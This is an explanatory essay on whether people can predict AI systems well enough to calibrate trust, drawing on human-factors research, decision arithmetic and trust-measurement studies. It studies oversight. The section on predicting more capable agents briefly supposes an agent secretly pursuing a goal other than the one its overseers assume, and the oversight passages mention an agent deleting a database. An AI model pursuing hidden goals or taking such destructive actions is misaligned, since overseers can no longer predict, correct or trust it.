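# Can people predict AI systems well enough to know when to trust them?

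## What trust in a machine is and why it depends on prediction

Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, study trust in automation. They examine when people let a machine do a task, when people do it themselves, and how well either choice fits what the machine can do. Automation here means any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process, from an autopilot to a boiler controller. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See of research from cockpits, ships, factories and cars, provides one of the field's most cited definitions of trust. Artificial intelligence has since added a much larger set of machines. People use AI systems to draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and they must decide whether to accept the result, usually without checking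 it fully. That decision depends on what they expect the system to do.

### A ship and a paper mill

Lee and See begin with failures caused by too much trust in machines and by too little. Their example of too much trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The following evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

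In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a GPS antenna cable that had separated 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading with no correction for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite fixes. Lee and See wrote that the ship was adrift for 24 hours, but the NTSB found that the crew had missed the error for more than 34.

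The officers had several chances to catch the error. The receiver's small screen showed the letters DR, for dead reckoning, and SOL, which meant that it had no valid satellite position. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. An alarm would have sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate had differed by more than 200 metres, but once the receiver changed modes, both came from the same speed and heading data, so they agreed. A separate radio system, Loran-C, had the correct position, but nobody carefully compared the two. On the last evening the second officer failed to find an expected buoy but told the captain he had seen it. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

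The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, flaws in the equipment's design and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. It also suggested that three and a half years of good service had persuaded the officers that they no longer needed to check their position against a second source. They were right to expect the GPS to work on an ordinary day, but wrong about how it would fail. When the signal had been lost before, the radar map had jumped about and the alarm had sounded, so the officers apparently took a steady map and a silent alarm to mean that the position was correct.

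The example of too little trust comes from paper mills that the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost some of their benefit. They had judged a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. One told Zuboff, in a passage quoted by Lee and See, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". Lee and See class the operators' refusal as a failure of trust but give no figures on how well the controllers worked. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes pulp-mill workers who were unsure what the symbols on their screens meant or what pressing a button did, and an operator who cannot tell what a button does has some reason to be wary of it.

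### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or machine that acts on someone's behalf) will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Someone who can check every result instantly and without effort faces no uncertainty, and someone who loses nothing by a mistake is not vulnerable to it, so neither needs to rely on trust.

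People rely on a system when they let it carry out the task or when they act on its output. Earlier writers often failed to distinguish trust from this behaviour. Some defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention, and others defined it as the state of being at risk, which makes it the outcome of an action. Lee and See separate these concepts using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a thing give rise to an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

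People do not always rely on a machine they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than doing the job by hand. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Conversely, a clerk whose employer requires an AI tool may rely on it all day without trusting it. How often people use a system is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it. Reliance also comes in degrees, as when an editor accepts a machine's draft but checks every number in it.

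Researchers use two terms from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or bias their decisions towards what it shows. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system, while the mill operators, in Lee and See's interpretation, disused their controllers.

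Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and operators can stop heeding even an accurate alarm when faults are rare. Suppose that one check in a thousand involves a fault, and that an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one per cent of healthy cases. Over a thousand checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. The alarm is right 99 per cent of the time, yet an operator who hears it has a one-in-eleven chance of finding a fault. Designers who set the sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is will produce this result unintentionally. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which managers and designers automate a function without regard for how it affects the people who still work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. Something similar happened on the *Royal Majesty*, where automation had turned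 watch officers who once worked out the ship's position themselves into passive monitors of a display.

Misuse and disuse describe what people do with a system. The corresponding errors in attitude are overtrust, which is trusting the system more than its capabilities justify, and distrust, which is trusting it less than they justify. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities.

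### What people base their trust on

Lee and See group the information that can support trust under three headings. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* shows how much performance, process and purpose can differ. Its performance had been excellent for years, and the officers had little else to judge it by. If they had understood its process, they would have known that it fell back on dead reckoning when it lost the satellites, and that the autopilot ignored the marker that flagged such data as invalid. Its purpose was also a reason for caution, because the manufacturer had designed it in the 1980s as a stand-alone instrument for a person to read. On this ship it fed positions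 to an autopilot from another company, whose engineers had not expected a GPS unit to send anything except GPS data.

People also reason from one basis to another. They infer a sound mechanism from a long run of good results, and they use a description of the mechanism to estimate how the system will perform in a case they have not seen. Each inference ends in an expectation about future behaviour, so all three bases involve prediction. But predictability, which is how well a particular observer can say in advance what a system will do, differs from reliability, which is how often the system does its task correctly. A clock that is always ten minutes slow is unreliable but predictable, and an owner who knows about the error can still use it to catch a train. The GPS receiver was highly reliable, but the officers could not have said what it would do when a cable came loose.

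Lee and See match performance, process and purpose with three components of trust between people. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) distinguished these components in *Trust in close relationships*, which surveyed established couples. Predictability concerns a partner's specific behaviour, which one learns from experience. Dependability concerns the partner's character. Faith is a feeling of security about the partner's motives, even in situations where the past offers no guide. In the paper's model, trust grows in that order as a relationship matures.

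The evidence for this growth is modest. Looking back after forty years, Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, calls the study "seriously under-powered", meaning its sample was too small for firm results, and adds that research on how trust develops is still scarce. The study's definition of trust has held up better. It treated trust as an expectation, tied to the probability a person assigns to future events, so even between lovers trust is partly a forecast. Rempel now also distinguishes people who confidently expect harm, and can at least take precautions against something definite, from people who have no idea what to expect.

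Trust in a machine can develop in the reverse order, starting with faith. Bonnie Muir, who applied the couples model to automation in the 1980s, expected the same stages. In her account, as Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) summarise it, trust starts when the operator forms a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict the system. But in Muir's later experiments with Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it, and developed a sense of its dependability and predictability afterwards. Lee and See resolve the conflict by dropping the idea of fixed stages. In their account, trust forms from whatever information is available, and a newcomer to a machine usually has a description of its purpose but no experience with it. Anyone using a new AI product for the first time is in much the same position.

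### Language models and their overseers

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time, computing which fragment should come next. The prompt is the text it receives, including the question, any instructions and any attached documents. AI developers use the word "agent" in a narrower sense, to mean a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a company's files to carry out a task over many steps. A model version is one trained model. Developers replace versions every few months, and a product can keep its name and appearance when the model behind it changes.

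Developers make a language model by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, rather than by writing rules for its answers. The training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the outputs score well on examples and tests that the developers have chosen. The developers can inspect every number and still not know what the model will do, because the numbers carry no labels and a single answer can depend on billions of them. Researchers have worked out some of the structure inside such networks, but not enough to derive a model's answer to an arbitrary new prompt without running it. Overseers therefore have little information about process. Purpose is a weaker guide as well. Lee and See argued that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, but the designers' intentions reach a trained network's behaviour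 only through training, which may or may not have produced what they wanted.

An overseer is anyone who must judge how an AI system behaves, and there are three kinds. A user checks the system's output. For example, a lawyer who has asked for a summary of a judgment must predict which statements in it are likely to be wrong, since checking them all would take as long as reading the judgment. A supervisor watches an agent and must predict its next actions well enough to know when to step in, ideally before it does something harmful, such as deleting a database. An evaluator tests a model before release, for its developer, a government or an independent group. Evaluators have to generalize the furthest, because they use a limited set of tests to predict how the model will behave with perhaps millions of users, in situations the tests didn't include.

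### The argument in four premises

There is a simple argument that none of these overseers can do the job well.

1. Appropriate reliance needs trust that tracks what the system will do.
2. Trust can track what the system will do only if the overseer has an accurate prediction of it, or an adequate substitute for one.
3. People learn to predict a system only if its behaviour is regular in ways they can grasp, they get feedback, and the system stays the same.
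4. Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, meet these conditions poorly.

So overseers cannot calibrate their trust in frontier models well.

The argument depends largely on what counts as a substitute for prediction. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not need to understand how a GPS receiver fails, because regular comparison with Loran-C would have exposed the error whatever its cause. Lee and See point out that people also trust engineers they have never met, because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Even if all the argument's claims about human prediction are true, its conclusion follows only if overseers of AI lack checks or institutions of similar strength.

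Learning can also fail when only one of its conditions is missing. The receiver on the *Royal Majesty* followed a fixed rule, and the officers knew what its symbols meant, but they lacked feedback because the map looked the same whether the position was right or wrong. Distrust can also cut off feedback, because operators who refuse to use a controller see little of how it performs and so have little reason to change their minds.

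How poorly frontier models meet the conditions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between overseers. A user who asks for a fact and then looks it up gets feedback within a minute. A supervisor may notice an agent's mistake the same day or find it months later in the accounts. An evaluator who judges that a model will never do some rare and disastrous thing gets no clear feedback unless the model does it.

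## How accurate a prediction calibrated trust requires

According to the argument's first premise, people can rely on a system appropriately only if their trust tracks what it will do. They do not have to predict everything it does. A writer can use a spelling checker sensibly without foreseeing each correction, but an engineer who lets an agent change a live database needs to be nearly certain that it will not do a few specific things. How accurate the prediction has to be depends on how much harm accepting a mistake would do, and on whether the overseer can tell in advance which cases are likely to go wrong.

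### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and distrust below it.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose a system's success rate ranges from 50 to 100 per cent depending on the task, but a user's confidence in it ranges only from 70 to 80 per cent. This user has poor resolution, because their trust changes little when the system's capability changes a lot. They trust the system too much on its worst tasks and too little on its best.

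Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A person with high functional specificity might trust a program's summaries but doubt its arithmetic, while someone with low functional specificity trusts the whole product equally. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment, including when the surroundings cause the change. For example, a driver might trust automatic steering less once snow starts to fall. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had low temporal specificity, since their trust did not drop when the receiver lost its satellite signal.

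Forecasters use "calibration" in a closely related sense. If it rains on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But these forecasts have no resolution, meaning they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, so they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Resolution is possible only if something visible in advance goes along with success or failure, and equally reliable systems can differ in this. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing a research field of that name, describes six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have an expected performance of 62.5 per cent over roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. One does worse as the road gets more winding, so a passenger with a map can predict how it will do. Another does worse as fog thickens. Two depend on both conditions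 in a fairly simple way. The last two vary so irregularly that only a complicated formula could describe the pattern, if there is one.

If a car completes 999 of every 1,000 trips, passengers who predict success on every trip will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, even if nobody could have known which trip would fail. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how bad the failure is.

### When relying pays

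Suppose that an overseer can either accept an output or set it aside with no gain or loss. Accepting a correct output gains 1, and accepting an error costs α, so α is the number of correct outputs needed to make up for one accepted error. If the output has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it brings an expected gain of

*p* − α(1 − *p*).

This is positive when *p*(1 + α) is greater than α, so the overseer should rely on the system only when

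*p* > α/(1 + α).

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, the confidence threshold for relying on an output is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if an error does 9 times as much harm as a success does good, and to 99 per cent if it does 99 times as much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the same threshold to study when people would deploy a language model. The threshold is higher if the overseer has a better option than setting the output aside. For instance, if doing the task by hand is sure to bring half the benefit of a success, the 90 per cent threshold rises to 95 per cent.

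Suppose a model handles 1,000 tasks, 800 routine and 200 unusual, and each error carries a penalty of 9. It gets 780 of the routine tasks right (97.5 per cent) and 120 of the unusual ones (60 per cent), for an overall accuracy of 90 per cent.

| What the user relies on the model for | Correct outputs accepted | Errors accepted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 900 | 100 | 900 − 900 = 0 |
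| Routine tasks only | 780 | 20 | 780 − 180 = 600 |
| Unusual tasks only | 120 | 80 | 120 − 720 = −600 |

A user who knows only the average cannot choose between tasks. This user's 90 per cent confidence is correct on average, but relying on the model for every task gains no more than never using it. A user who can tell the two groups apart gains 600. A user could lose 600 simply by doing the easy work personally and giving the model whatever looks difficult.

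Resolution is as valuable as it can be in this example, because the average success rate equals the threshold. If an error lost only 1, relying on the system for every task would gain 800 and relying on it only for routine tasks would gain 760, so separating the two groups wouldn't help. Separating them helps only when an error loses between 1.5 and 39, and it helps most at 9. Above 39, even routine tasks aren't worth the risk.

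In the example, a user who thinks the model gets 92 per cent of routine tasks right underestimates it by several percentage points, but makes the same decisions as someone who knows the true figure. An estimate only needs to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. Putting a case on the wrong side does more harm the further its true chance of success is from the threshold. Relying on the model for an unusual task loses 3 on average, while turning it down for a routine one forgoes only 0.75. A user who mistakes half of the unusual tasks for routine ones therefore ends up with 300 instead of 600.

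*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. By the same arithmetic, whether this is right depends on how much an error loses. For example, one system might be right 95 per cent of the time, with errors that nobody can foresee, and another right only 62.5 per cent of the time, with errors that users can always foresee and avoid. If a correct answer gains 1 and an error loses 9, the first system gains 500 over 1,000 tasks and the second gains 625. If an error loses only 1, the first gains 900 and the second still gains 625.

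Checking can replace prediction if it takes little enough effort. If a check caught every error and reduced the gain by 0.1 per task, the user in the main example could check everything and gain 800, more than the user who sorts the tasks perfectly but checks none. This is why the argument's second premise allows for an adequate substitute.

There is some evidence that poor resolution hurts real users' results more than a wrong overall level of trust. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure how often a person follows an AI system's recommendation when it conflicts with the person's own judgment. They split the gap between that person's results and the best attainable results into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right number of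 times but in the wrong cases. In the example above, the right number of tasks on which to rely on the model is 800. A user who picked 800 tasks at random would have no reliance loss but would expect to gain nothing, so the full 600 would be discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the advice too much. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the best attainable result came from following the advice on the wrong questions. The size of that shortfall is uncertain, because the best attainable result assumes an ideal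 decision-maker who uses all the information in the data, and in the main estimate this ideal was fitted and evaluated on the same data. A second estimate, designed to avoid that problem, supported the same conclusions.

### What there is to predict

Overseers can try to predict how often a system succeeds on average, whether it will succeed on the case at hand, what its output will contain, how it will behave in a new kind of situation, and whether it will ever do something rare and severe. These predictions get harder in roughly that order.

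A few hundred scored examples are enough to estimate a system's average success to within a few percentage points, if future tasks resemble the examples. That is enough to choose between two products, or to automate a job in which errors do little harm. But a lawyer deciding which sentence of a summary to check needs a prediction about the case at hand, which the average doesn't provide. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predicting success on a particular case as a separate problem from doing the task. A person or another program can use features of the case to estimate whether the system will succeed, without being able to do the task. For example, a passenger who can't drive can still learn that a self-driving car does badly in fog.

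Predicting the content of an output is harder, because many different outputs may be equally good. It is also often unnecessary and sometimes undesirable. In the paper's example, a client orders a marketing speech from a language model and hopes to be surprised by it. The client wants to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade its audience, but not how it will be worded. People need to predict content when they must act before they see it. A pedestrian stepping onto a crossing needs to know whether the car will stop. A supervisor who wants to prevent an agent's next command from doing damage must predict something about that command, unless the software holds each command until the supervisor has read it.

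In a new kind of situation, the overseer has no record of the model's successes and failures. If a company has used a model to handle refunds and now wants it to answer medical questions, the company must extrapolate, either from an idea of how the model works or from its behaviour on tasks that seem similar. An evaluator deciding whether a model is fit for release has the same problem on a larger scale.

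Rare and severe acts matter most for decisions about permissions, such as whether an agent may delete files or send money. Under the reliance rule, relying on a system is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 1/(1 + α), where α is the number of correct outputs whose gains one error would wipe out. If that number is 9,999, the overseer must be confident that errors are rarer than one in 10,000. Someone who has used the system 300 times without trouble cannot tell that rate from one in 1,000, and even deliberate testing needs a very large number of trials to set a useful bound. Rare and severe acts are not always harder to predict, however. An agent that has no access to a database cannot delete it, and an overseer can be sure of this while knowing very little else about what the agent will do.

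### Predicting an agent more capable than oneself

Some writers on AI hold that people cannot predict an agent more capable than themselves. The idea goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers did not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves exactly.

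This rules out only complete and exact prediction. A weak chess player can still foresee many of a master's moves, such as recapturing a queen. The argument also applies only in domains with room for superior play. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows the best moves, and Arbital makes an exception for domains this simple and closed. Unpredictability also doesn't imply superiority. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a system that is less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about.

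More importantly for overseers, someone who cannot predict the moves may still predict the result. In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur trying to predict the next move can only guess the one that looks best to an amateur, so the guess is the same whichever player is to move. Believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't help the amateur predict single moves, but it does let the amateur confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

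Arbital describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore identical for both players, but the forecast of the game's result is very different. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should suppose that it has found something good and expect to lose sooner, but should put the same move by RandomBlue down to chance and expect to win sooner. A person can therefore know something about a capable agent that no list of probabilities for its next move would show.

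Predicting the result requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that the outcome is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". In the essay's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but is sure of arriving, because the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to stay, the same planning and knowledge would make missing the flight almost certain. Greater capability makes the result easier to predict when the observer is right about the goal, but it also increases the error of a prediction based on the wrong goal. Overseers of a trained model are often still trying to establish what its goal is.

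One reply is that people can infer a goal from results. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay compared the driver to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will switch on. Because the temperature stays constant while the heating switches on and off, an observer can tell that something is controlling it without seeing the mechanism. Arbital adds that some inferences do not require knowing the goal. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

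These replies work best while circumstances stay the same. A driver who has taken ten passengers to the airport may want them to catch their flights or may only want to collect a fare there, and the ten trips fit both goals. The difference appears only when a passenger asks to go somewhere else. So anyone who infers a goal from past results still faces the difficulty of predicting behaviour in a new kind of situation. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes an agent that builds its own successor and must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Evaluators who approve a model for release are in a similar position. They don't need to predict its exact outputs, but they need good grounds for believing that it is competent and has the goals they think it has.

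### How researchers measure trust and its calibration

To find out how well people's trust is calibrated, researchers need to measure both the trust and the system's capability in comparable terms. Trust is harder to measure, because in most studies the researchers set the capability themselves, for example by giving different groups a system that is right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

The most common way to measure trust is a questionnaire. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that about 40 per cent of the papers they reviewed measured trust only by self-report, about 26 per cent only by behaviour and about 20 per cent by both, while the rest were theoretical. Ratings come closest to measuring trust as an attitude, but a rating of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular success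 rate. A rise in the rating therefore shows that trust has grown, but not whether it was too high or too low.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. Researchers most commonly compared groups and counted trust as calibrated if people trusted the more reliable system more. People can meet this standard while trusting the poor system too much and the good one too little, and several of the reviewed studies reported a tendency in that direction. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability, which Wischnewski and colleagues consider an improvement. But a correlation does not measure how much trust changes. The user described earlier, whose confidence rose only from 70 to 80 per cent while capability rose from 50 to 100, could still show a perfect correlation.

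Researchers who observe behaviour typically count how often people agree with a system's recommendation, or how often they abandon their own answer for it. Agreement alone is weak evidence of trust, since a person may have reached the same answer independently. People also delegate tasks for reasons other than trust, such as wanting less work. Many studies define appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Guo and colleagues criticise this definition because it ignores what the person could have known at the time. Under this definition, the user who gained 600 in the worked example relied inappropriately 20 times, although no information available to them would have improved the decision.

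A fairer standard is to work out the best behaviour in advance. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The experimenters could therefore calculate how many images a participant should hand to an automated aid. Handing over 18 could then count as too many, and 10 as too few. Eighteen of the 96 papers used this type of measure. It works only if people can choose how much to delegate, which passengers in a fully automated car cannot.

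Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on a common scale. In their planned experiment, players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot that sorts 20, 50 or 80 per cent of its shapes in time. The game pauses every 20 shapes for players to rate their trust in the robot. A common scale would express overtrust as a number, but trust, reliance and capability should not always match. Someone who rightly believes that a system succeeds 90 per cent of the time should give it none of the work if the threshold for relying on it is 95 per cent, and perhaps all of it if the threshold is 80 per cent.

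Researchers can also ask people to bid for the use of a system. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI assistants, participants stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and compared the bid for it with a price that the bid could not affect. Someone who bid $8 when the price was $3 would get the subscription for $3, and someone who bid less than the price would pay nothing and go without. Participants therefore had no reason to understate or exaggerate. But a bid reflects everything a person values in an assistant, including its tone, as well as how much they need one. A bid for a week's use also doesn't show which tasks they would trust the assistant with. Bids for help with a single task would be more specific.

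The most direct test of prediction is to ask people for the probability that a system will get a case right, then compare their answers with what happens. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower scores are better. In the worked example, a user who always says 90 per cent scores 0.09, while one who says 97.5 per cent for routine tasks and 60 per cent for unusual ones scores 0.0675. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from resolution. But the Brier score doesn't measure what this small difference is worth, which is 600 when an error costs 9 and nothing when it costs 1.

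Good forecasts do not guarantee good decisions either. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants received advice from an algorithm about whether a defendant would be arrested again. Participants estimated the probability of rearrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. They did better with the probabilities, and their yes-or-no answers did not follow from their probabilities by any fixed rule. Researchers could see this only because the experiment collected both. From the decisions alone, they could not have told whether participants misjudged the risk or misused a sound estimate of it.

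Both reviews favour combining methods. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's ratings didn't match their behaviour, and recommend pairing validated questionnaires with observed reliance. Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that weak measurement often limits what studies can show about attempts to improve calibration. They also found that none of the 96 papers reported a field study and only a few recruited experts, so most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers with little to lose if the machine is wrong.

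## What operators of conventional automation learned to predict, and what surprised them

Some of the first experiments on how people learn to trust a machine used a simulated milk plant. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the psychologist Neville Moray and two of his students, Bonnie Muir and John Lee (who later co-wrote Lee and See's review), had people run the plant while the researchers introduced faults of known size. Participants could switch between doing part of the work themselves and handing it to an automatic controller, so the researchers could track trust and reliance from one run to the next as the machine got worse or better.

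### A pump that makes errors

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant to repeat Muir and Moray's work. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk goes back to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator controls the heating by hand, but can either type in a pump rate or leave the pump to its automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry.

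Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports two experiments in which participants rated their trust in a simulated plant's pump that made different kinds of error. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they did the work by hand when they distrusted it. A fault in one function of a component also lowered trust in another of its functions, but not in an independent component of the same plant.

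Lee and See also report that, in the experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error did. Operators can correct for a constant error, just as the owner of a clock that is always ten minutes slow can add ten minutes, but they can't correct for an error that changes each time.

The repeat did not confirm this result. Twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba ran nine versions of the plant four times each. The pump either delivered the requested rate, exceeded it by 10 per cent every time, or varied randomly around it, typically by about 2 per cent. Three students let the vat run dry, so the analysis covers only the other nine students. The kind of error had no reliable effect on their overall trust. Trust rose slightly over the four runs when the pump was accurate (from 77.5 to 81.7 on a 100-point scale) and when its error was random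 (from 76.9 to 80.4), but not when its error was constant. In Muir and Moray's experiment, trust had grown under constant error but not under variable error.

A sample of nine can easily miss a real effect, and the sizes of the errors may also explain the difference. Random errors of about 2 per cent tend to cancel out over a run, while a constant excess of 10 per cent accumulates. The students pasteurized 90.8 per cent of the milk with the constant error and 95.1 per cent with the random one. In interviews afterwards, nine of the twelve said they had noticed something was wrong but could not describe how the errors differed, and an operator can predict a constant fault only after working out what the constant is.

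### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee ran four more experiments in the milk plant for *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). He found that a fault changed operators' trust gradually, over several trials, whether the fault was brief or lasting.

According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe this change. A simple equation of that kind is

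*dT*/*dt* = (*C* − *T*)/τ,

where *T* is the operator's trust, *C* is the level of trust that the machine's current performance justifies, and τ is a time constant. Trust moves towards the justified level quickly when the gap is large and more slowly as the gap closes. Suppose that τ is three trials and that a fault lowers the justified level from 80 to 40. After three trials, trust will have fallen only to about 55. If an engineer then repairs the fault, trust will have climbed back only to about 71 after three more trials. The operator trusts the machine too much during the fault and too little after the repair. When faults come and go faster than the operator's trust can adjust, trust will be wrong most of the time, even if it is right on average.

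In this equation trust always returns to its old level eventually, but Lee and Moray found that it did not fully recover after the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators who switched to manual control no longer got feedback about the automation. Operators can see how well a pump controller works only while it is running the pump. Some other kinds of automation don't have this problem. For example, a system that highlights possible targets on a screen shows its suggestions even to someone who ignores them.

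When a machine had a persistent fault, operators' trust in it fell at first, then began to recover while the fault was still there, because they came to understand the fault and work around it. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can learn to predict a faulty machine.

Lee and See cite an experiment by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and used a system less if it had started out unreliable, even after its reliability improved. Researchers' estimates of the level of reliability below which trust collapses range from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system and the setting. Operators' trust seems to depend on when failures happen, what harm they do and whether anyone expected them, as well as how many there are.

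### Confidence in one's own ability

Operators deciding whether to take manual control have to predict their own performance as well as the machine's. John Lee asked participants to rate their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in themselves and low trust in the controllers, and automatic control when they had low confidence in themselves. A statistical model combining these ratings with each person's general preference for manual or automatic control accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

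People can misjudge themselves as badly as they misjudge machines. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens that Lee and See describe, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another experiment, by Kantowitz and colleagues, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. This made sense, since drivers who know the streets have a better alternative to the aid.

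Self-confidence may also explain why reliance differed so much between the original milk-plant experiment and its repeat. Muir and Moray's participants left the pump in automatic mode 11.67 per cent of the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for the Tsukuba students. Jieun Lee suggests that the students were more used to automation than people had been three decades earlier, and that a difficult first session of manual practice had undermined their confidence. In interviews, students said they had found the task hard and expected the automatic mode to get them a better score.

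### Failures that nobody notices

People who trust a machine tend to watch it less, so they can miss the failures that would correct their trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this in two experiments with 40 people. In a computer flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults in the aircraft, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

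*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same simulation, gives more detail. Twenty-four adults completed twelve 10-minute blocks, each containing 16 faults at unpredictable times. The system caught 14 faults in every block for one group and 9 in every block for another. For a third group, it switched between 14 and 9 from block to block. The third group's detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant groups' rates stayed low. The two constant groups did not differ significantly, even though one group's system missed 7 faults in every block and the other's missed only 2. When the researchers switched the system off for the last two blocks, the constant groups improved but still detected fewer faults than the third group.

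A constant failure rate is easier to predict than a changing one, but it led to worse supervision. Knowing the rate did not help participants predict which fault the system would miss next, so they could only keep checking the gauges. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and if the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself after 10 seconds. Participants who rarely checked would therefore have seen few failures and had little reason to check more often.

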